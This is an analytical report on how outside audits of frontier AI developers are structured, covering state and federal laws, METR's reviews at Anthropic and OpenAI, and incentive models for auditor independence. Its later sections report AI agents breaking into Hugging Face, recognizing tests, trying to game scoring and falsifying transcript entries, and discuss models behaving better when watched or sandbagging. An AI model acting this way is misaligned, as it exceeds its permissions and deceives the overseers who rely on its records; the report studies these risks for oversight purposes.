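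The developer may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model in use and for five years afterward.

Another clause is confusing because it exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials from public records requests but doesn't give officials a way to obtain them. Lawmakers evidently thought that officials might get one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general could perhaps get it through a lawsuit.

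Keeping some details from the public is reasonable, but there is less reason to keep them from the regulator. Its officials will receive confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, so the state already trusts them with sensitive information. If an auditor reports that a safeguard failed and the developer redacts the details for cybersecurity reasons, officials will have to decide whether to investigate without knowing what went wrong.

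The act doesn't regulate drafts either. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so the developer can ask for changes to a draft before then. Without the drafts, officials would struggle to detect the kind of softening that New York's regulator found in its bank cases.

Employees could fill some of the gap by reporting a developer that misled its auditor. The act protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the state about violations, but someone must still be willing to come forward.

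### A federal version of the same audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill takes its provisions from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Its yearly audit closely follows the Illinois wording. The developer would hire the auditor under the same rules on financial interests and fees, and could restrict notes and copies. But the auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop developers from writing very weak ones. The audit would be narrower than in Illinois in one respect, because it would test only whether the developer follows its framework and would leave out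 its other public statements about risk.

The audit would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would therefore cover a well-funded startup whose revenue is too low for the Illinois law to apply.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power, but not lower them. When reviewing the thresholds, the department would have to consider advances in training efficiency. Yet greater efficiency is a reason to lower the computing threshold, since it lets a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

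The bill is inconsistent about who would see the full audit report. One clause gives federal officials only a redacted copy, even if they ask for access. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The second clause appears to cover audit reports. If so, the federal regulator would see the full report, which officials in Illinois may not see.

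### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has stronger rules for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, in addition to the yearly audit of whether it follows the framework.

An IVO would work roughly like this:

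1. It applies for a license with a plan that sets out its methods, and must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer hires it and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any important limits on its access.
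4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO then has 7 days to judge whether the response is good enough.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

Officials could also demand the full report and the evidence behind it, and they could review redactions that seemed too broad. This would give the government far better information than the Illinois audit does. Sending the report to the developer and the regulator at the same time would stop the developer from editing the final version first. A developer could still press the IVO to change a draft, unless Commerce adopted a rule against it.

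The standard leaves a lot to the IVO's judgment. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model offers benefits worth $200 billion and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $300 billion and it fails. No one can measure such a small probability reliably, so an IVO that wanted to please its client could choose the lower figure without saying anything provably false.

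The risk of losing its license helps an IVO resist this temptation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. IVOs therefore have a reason to report problems, even minor ones, because those reports might protect them later.

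But the threat depends on someone discovering that the IVO was wrong. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before one happened, if it ever did. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest thing in these measures to a back-check. The bill doesn't require such checks at random, or require a different IVO to do them.

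IVOs may also find it hard to meet the requirement to be independent of the AI industry, because developers would hire them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". With so few possible clients, an IVO might not survive losing one. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department and requires GAO to report annually on IVOs' number, capacity and independence.

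IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Someone who suffered serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who died, could sue only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill would remove most of the threat of being sued, which is one of the main reasons to expect auditors to resist their clients.

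### California's voluntary system

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires AI developers to get an audit. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", according to his office.

Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with California before they check the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered only audits that state law required, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version can also cover voluntary audits.

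The independence rules are broader than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It may not check its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. It must keep the documents supporting its results for ten years and tell the company about any serious gaps in its evidence. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

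Lawmakers weakened one rule before passing the bill. Drafts published by CalMatters would have stopped auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the work ended. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can take one as soon as their work on it ends.

Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence requirements by following their profession's own standards, which cover independence. This spares them from following two sets of rules. But such standards did not prevent the narrow assessments of Google and Facebook.

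SB 813 requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating a more select group of auditors as IVOs, based on their expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, and must send the state a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The California IVO has the same name as the federal one but much less power, because no company has to hire it or give it access.

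Companies may still want an audit because it could help them in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have made certification a defense against claims of injury or damage, and a later draft would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's chosen standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This reduces the risk that a weak audit could protect a company, which Gray had warned about in the FTC's privacy cases.

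An earlier version of SB 813 defined audits as checks of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety or reliability. The final version defines them as checks of a company's internal controls, so a company could pass by having sound procedures even if the auditor never tested its model.

Voluntary audits can also mislead the public. AB 1405 requires the auditor to report to the company, but the company does not have to publish the result, so it could keep a bad one private. This may already happen with New York City's hiring audits.

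### New York and the European Union

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, omits an audit clause that an earlier version contained. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in New York or California. Developers in New York must still meet safety and reporting duties, but the state does not require them to pay an outside auditor to check their compliance.

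Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to let independent outsiders test those models directly. This is closer to an engineer measuring a chimney's emissions than to an auditor reading a company's procedures.

The developer still chooses the evaluators, and the code has two broad exceptions to outside testing. A developer can skip the tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip them if it looks for qualified evaluators early on and fails to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception makes sense while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that offered low pay or poor access might receive few applications and then use the exception.

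### Arguments over the laws

Supporters of independent verification argue that legislators can't write detailed technical rules fast enough. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing IVOs and let them improve their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

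Competition among verifiers could produce better tests and lower prices, but it could also produce more lenient auditors, as it did in Gujarat, because the customers are the companies under review. Whether verifiers compete on quality will depend on how well the government checks them.

Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it is not a neutral judge of the AI verification proposals it compares in its publications. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Freedman argues that the California law gives companies a credible way to show that their safeguards work. The credibility of that method will depend largely on criteria the state has not yet written.

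Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, while the campaign group Oakland Privacy supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A more general objection to state laws is that developers may have to follow different rules in each state. Obernolte makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, which he says would give developers "clear rules of the road". Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, also thinks Congress should pass similar legislation, but says it has been unwilling to because many of its members are captive to special interests.

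The federal bill would override the state audit laws. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the Illinois law, the RAISE Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as targets. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. A June draft of the wider federal legislation would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

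The federal system would probably be stricter than the Illinois audit for the largest developers, because they would need IVOs. The two systems are closer for a developer too small to need one. The federal system would set minimum requirements for that developer's framework and give its auditor better access, but the audit would no longer cover the developer's other statements about risk.

In early September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On September 16, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately on AI. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have passed since. If it became law in 2027, it could end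 the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

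## How much control do AI developers have over outside reviews today?

The first Illinois audits will not begin before 2028, but several AI developers already let outsiders review their work by agreement. METR, a nonprofit, carries out many of these reviews and takes no payment for them from the companies, which removes the usual reason to suspect an auditor of leniency. But the developers still decide what METR sees and which facts it may publish. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

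### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help it build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than its safety plans assume. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who spent August 12 to October 29 at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

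METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's preferred answer is hard to determine, since fast progress may impress investors and alarm regulators.

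METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with the terms of the review, which let Anthropic redact any information that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for them, saying that the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers".

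METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. This is much more open than the edited bank reports in New York, whose readers could not tell that anything was missing.

Anthropic also narrowed the review's scope midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, so the change is not evidence that the figures looked bad. But a company that can drop checks during a review could do so because one is going badly.

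### What readers can still check

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. The public numbers show that progress probably sped up, but they fit anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. Readers who accept "around twice" have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

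Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, although METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a bigger problem for predicting what happens next. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

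Outsiders can still challenge METR's reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less than half of the speed-up. He uses a model in which progress depends on both research labor and the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor, progress rises by only about 46%. Progress doubles if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, and having more productive researchers gives it good reason to do so. The dispute is partly about whether to credit AI with the extra computing power that AI made worth buying, and partly about how much Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew, which outsiders have to estimate.

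A committee of the British House of Commons tried to get the missing evidence. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Publishing research methods could help competitors, but that is a weaker reason to refuse a parliamentary committee. The committee could perhaps have read the material in private, but White did not offer this option.

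### How Anthropic described its own figures

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

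The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it gave readers a different impression from the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

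Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, reached a firmer view from the public version. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

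In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought its sample size, questions and framing made it a poor guide to the overall risk. METR wrote two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to change its report. METR could see the non-public evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

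### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their review in unusual detail.

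OpenAI first planned for the team to spend two days at its offices. After reading the team's first report, it invited them back to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. After the second report, it invited them again and gave them fuller records. The three visits totaled six days. Sharing a draft with the company helped here, because OpenAI responded to the gaps by providing more evidence.

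The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Three people could not read all this in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response to the break-in. It answered seven questions about the agents' behavior. Those answers may be sound, but they don't cover whether OpenAI should have prevented the incident or handled it well.

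OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also revised the public report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

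| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to METR | None, but free use of AI models | None, but about $400,000 in free use of AI models |
| Time | About 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks | Three people, six days on site |
| Limits on scope | Anthropic dropped a planned check | OpenAI set the dates |
| Evidence | Internal research data and about 15 interviews | Messages, transcripts and answers from staff |
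| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Effect of redactions | Removed most of the most informative evidence | Removed nothing else important, apart from what METR noted |

### Other evaluators and their terms

METR is funded by donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost access to any one developer. Free use of companies' models is less of a concern than a fee would be, because METR uses the models for the research itself. But free use does lower METR's costs for as long as its relationship with a company lasts.

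Anthropic has since gone further than a single review. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in the company's offices, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. A company with these powers can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but it can make one much harder to defend in public by redacting the findings that support it.

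Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients. An audit rule that covered only shareholdings would not cover the business interest created by this partnership.

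Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, as can management. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

Government institutes don't need donations or fees. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. But it relies on developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, and White describes Anthropic's work with it as a collaboration. The detailed terms of these agreements are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a developer may influence a draft. The European AI Office is in a stronger position because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it.

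In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish a review, including a judgment on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. It could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. These terms would still keep much of the evidence from readers, because confidential information would include details such as a model's design, size and cost.

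### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a four-level scale for telling a thorough audit from a superficial one. They define a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The lowest of these "AI Assurance Levels" covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At each higher level, the auditor needs wider access for longer and must rely less on what the company says.

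They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top levels are therefore far above what they expected of companies in January 2026.

METR's six days at OpenAI fit the bottom of this scale because the time was short and OpenAI supplied the records. The team now based at Anthropic could in principle do more, because it can notice changes from month to month and ask for documents it was not offered. But it would struggle to reach the top level while Anthropic can end the arrangement.

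Some of METR's other work relies less on the company's word. In March 2026, it reported that an employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises are closer to direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. But the follow-up can still depend on trust. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

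### A small pool of reviewers

An auditor has to understand how AI developers train and test models. Few people outside the developers know enough, and the developers hire many of those who do. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The same small group of evaluators also works for several competing developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. Working with many developers makes METR better at comparing them, but anything it gets wrong or overlooks could affect reviews across the industry.

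*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside if accountants' independence rules applied to them.

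The criticism that METR does not appear independent is fair, but there is less evidence that its judgment is biased. METR rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, questioned the wording of the August report and publicized the extent of the redactions. This does not look like the work of a captured auditor, although it does not show how METR would handle a finding that threatened Anthropic's business.

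The field also lacks agreed methods, so more reviewers alone would not solve the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may be too early to speak of "auditing", because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Without such claims, a lenient review is harder to recognize, so readers have more reason to want the evidence as well as the reviewer's conclusion.

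### Access takes the place of the fee

An AI auditor can test a released model over the internet, but usually needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased one, read its full reasoning or look at how the company trained it. An engineer in Gujarat, by contrast, could measure smoke directly at the chimney.

Access to unreleased models can change a review's result. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. That argument is hard to defend given the scores of its unreleased models. Outsiders without access to those models would have had a much weaker case for the acceleration that METR reported.

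The auditor may also need the developer's word on points it cannot test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. According to Sato, a METR employee, OpenAI also received an interim report and redacted details of the checklist from the public one, but the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. The checklist was a reasonable way to deal with limited access, but like a management assertion, it offers little protection against a developer that answers falsely.

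METR openly acknowledges that this dependence affects its judgment. In its report on OpenAI, it wrote that it knew a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its main claims. In the Anthropic assessment, it noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR faces much the same pressure as auditors who depend on repeat business, even though it isn't paid.

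Developers have security reasons to limit access, apart from any wish to avoid criticism. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, a developer that let every evaluator copy its secrets would have to trust a small nonprofit's security as much as its own.

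METR still gets much less access than it wants. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to investigate an AI incident thoroughly, investigators must be able to interview staff, run every model involved and reproduce the behavior. It also thinks they should be able to search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred there. The OpenAI investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training.

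### Models that can recognize a test

Southern Water's staff had to find out when a sampler was coming, but an AI model can sometimes tell from the task itself that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Leaving the test unannounced does not prevent this. PulseAugur, an automated news digest, reports that METR raised this worry in March 2026 about Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that year. If the model recognized the tests of its behavior, good results would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

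A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having another AI review the model's reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not holding back. The same review caught many cases of cheating. This method works only if the developer shares the model's reasoning and that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that they were being tested and tried to work out how OpenAI would score them. Many wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relies on such records has to consider that the model may have tampered with them, even if the developer has been honest.

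## How should an ordered AI audit be built?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the White House, under a voluntary agreement, that they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will hire its own auditors, as the largest developers in Illinois will from 2028. A law could arrange all six control points differently, and some of the changes would take only a sentence or two of legal text.

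### When leniency pays

Penalties alone are unlikely to keep an auditor honest, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor could earn $8 million in future fees from a developer, and a lenient report raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client from 50% to 90%. The lenient report then adds 40% of $8 million, or $3.2 million, to the auditor's expected fees.

Now suppose a public body back-checks 20% of audits and catches half of the false reports it checks. A lenient auditor has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $32 million to outweigh the gain. In general, leniency pays when:

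added chance of keeping the client × future fees > share of audits checked × share of false reports caught × penalty

A penalty of $32 million is four times the fees at stake. A small firm or a nonprofit would go bankrupt long before paying it, and raising a fine above the value of everything a firm owns doesn't deter it any further. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Gain from leniency | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
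|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 million | 10% | $32 million |
| Back-checks cover 50% of audits | $3.2 million | 25% | $12.8 million |
| Back-checks cover 5% of audits | $3.2 million | 2.5% | $128 million |
| Back-checks catch 90% of false reports | $3.2 million | 18% | $17.8 million |
| Only $2 million of the fees is profit | $0.8 million | 10% | $8 million |
| A lottery assigns auditors | $0.4 million | 10% | $4 million |

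Under a lottery, the developer can't reward a lenient auditor with the next contract, so most of the gain from leniency disappears. In the last row, leniency is still assumed to add five percentage points to the auditor's chance of earning $8 million, because the developer might offer the auditor other work.

Random assignment also needs back-checks, because it does not remove the incentive to skip work. If a thorough audit costs $1.5 million more than a superficial one, an auditor who skips the work and invents the findings saves $1.5 million, whoever assigned the job. With a 10% chance of being caught, deterring this would take a $15 million penalty.

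The penalty can be removal from the register instead of a fine, which costs a firm $20 million if the right to do these audits is worth that much to it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the higher fees in Gujarat may have worked partly by giving auditors more to lose. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

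Large penalties can also hurt honest auditors. If back-checks wrongly fail 5% of the honest audits they cover, an honest auditor has a 1% chance per audit of a $32 million penalty, or an expected cost of $320,000. It would raise its fee or refuse the work. The heaviest penalties should therefore apply only to invented or hidden evidence, not to a judgment that another expert disputes.

The calculation leaves out professional pride, reputation and lawsuits, which all favor honesty, and any pressure from the regulator. It also treats leniency as a single decision, but an auditor who is lenient four years in a row has about a 34% chance of being caught at least once. Its biggest omission is unconscious bias, which no penalty can deter, and this is a reason to change who hires auditors as well as the penalties for lying.

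### Selection: a lottery from a register

The regulator would keep a register of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest, and draw a lead auditor for each developer at random. The developer could object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict or poor security. If developers could veto auditors without giving a reason, they would regain much of their power to choose who audits them. With five firms on the register, a developer with three vetoes could leave only the two most lenient in the draw.

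The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar, a federal clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors and assigns them to audits. Developers would opt in to the fee that funds it. Under an opt-in scheme, as under New York City's hiring law, a developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and a legal duty to take part would prevent that.

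The evidence from Gujarat and Italy for assigning auditors by lottery is fairly good by the standards of this field, but checking an AI developer takes more specialized knowledge than checking a chimney's emissions or a town's budget.

There may be too few qualified auditors for a real lottery, but even with two, neither can win the next audit by pleasing the developer. Finding enough expertise is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do. The lead could come from a fairly large group, including accounting and security-testing firms, while the few experts on biological weapons or AI deception work as subcontractors. People who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, who have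 many of the right skills.

This could dilute expertise, since a lead auditor who doesn't understand the specialists' work can't judge it. If only one firm is competent, the regulator should appoint it openly rather than hold a draw among weak candidates.

Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's voluntary system, wants verifiers to compete for clients instead. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes AI companies opting in to verification to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. A lottery can keep some of that competition. The regulator could give better odds to auditors that do well in back-checks, so that auditors compete on accuracy instead of on what developers think of them.

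### Payment: a central fee pool

Each developer would pay a levy into a central fee pool. The pool would pay auditors at set rates high enough to cover the work. The levy would depend on the developer's size and never on the audit's findings.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund and suggests that companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for top companies, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems.

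Nobody has isolated the effect of pooling audit fees. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend any payment model, though they wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends pooled fees, auditor rotation and repeat audits by the regulator for India's new environmental audits.

Developers will object that they can't control the cost. The pool could respond by publishing its rates and the hours each audit took, so that developers could challenge the rates in general without bargaining over their own auditor's fee. A levy based on spending also protects smaller developers, whom a flat fee of $10 million could ruin.

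Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers pay for the audits, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That may work for ordinary harms, but it works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer that covers at most $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

### Scope: questions the developer can't remove

The regulator would write a short list of questions that every audit must answer. For an AI developer, the list might be:

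1. Which models did the developer train or use during the year, including those it used only internally?
2. Did each one go through the promised tests, and was the version tested the same as the version in use?
3. How well did the safeguards hold up when a skilled attacker tried to get around them?
4. Did the developer's public statements about risk match its internal records?
5. If the developer changed a limit or a test, would its models have passed under the old rule?
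6. What did the auditor ask to see and not receive?

The fifth question covers a developer that raises its own danger threshold from 40% to 60% once a model gets close to 40%. The question makes the effect of the change visible but doesn't forbid it.

The two sets of Facebook assessments suggest, but do not prove, that required questions produce more criticism. There is no evidence about which questions work best for AI. Any fixed list may also go out of date or become a formality. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies tend to optimize for whatever a standard measures.

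The regulator can limit this by setting the questions but letting the auditor choose the methods. The auditor must also be free to follow up anything unexpected. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their tests and pass marks before they see the results. If the auditor files that plan with the regulator, a developer can't quietly drop a check halfway through, because the plan would show that it was missing and the auditor would have to explain the omission in the report.

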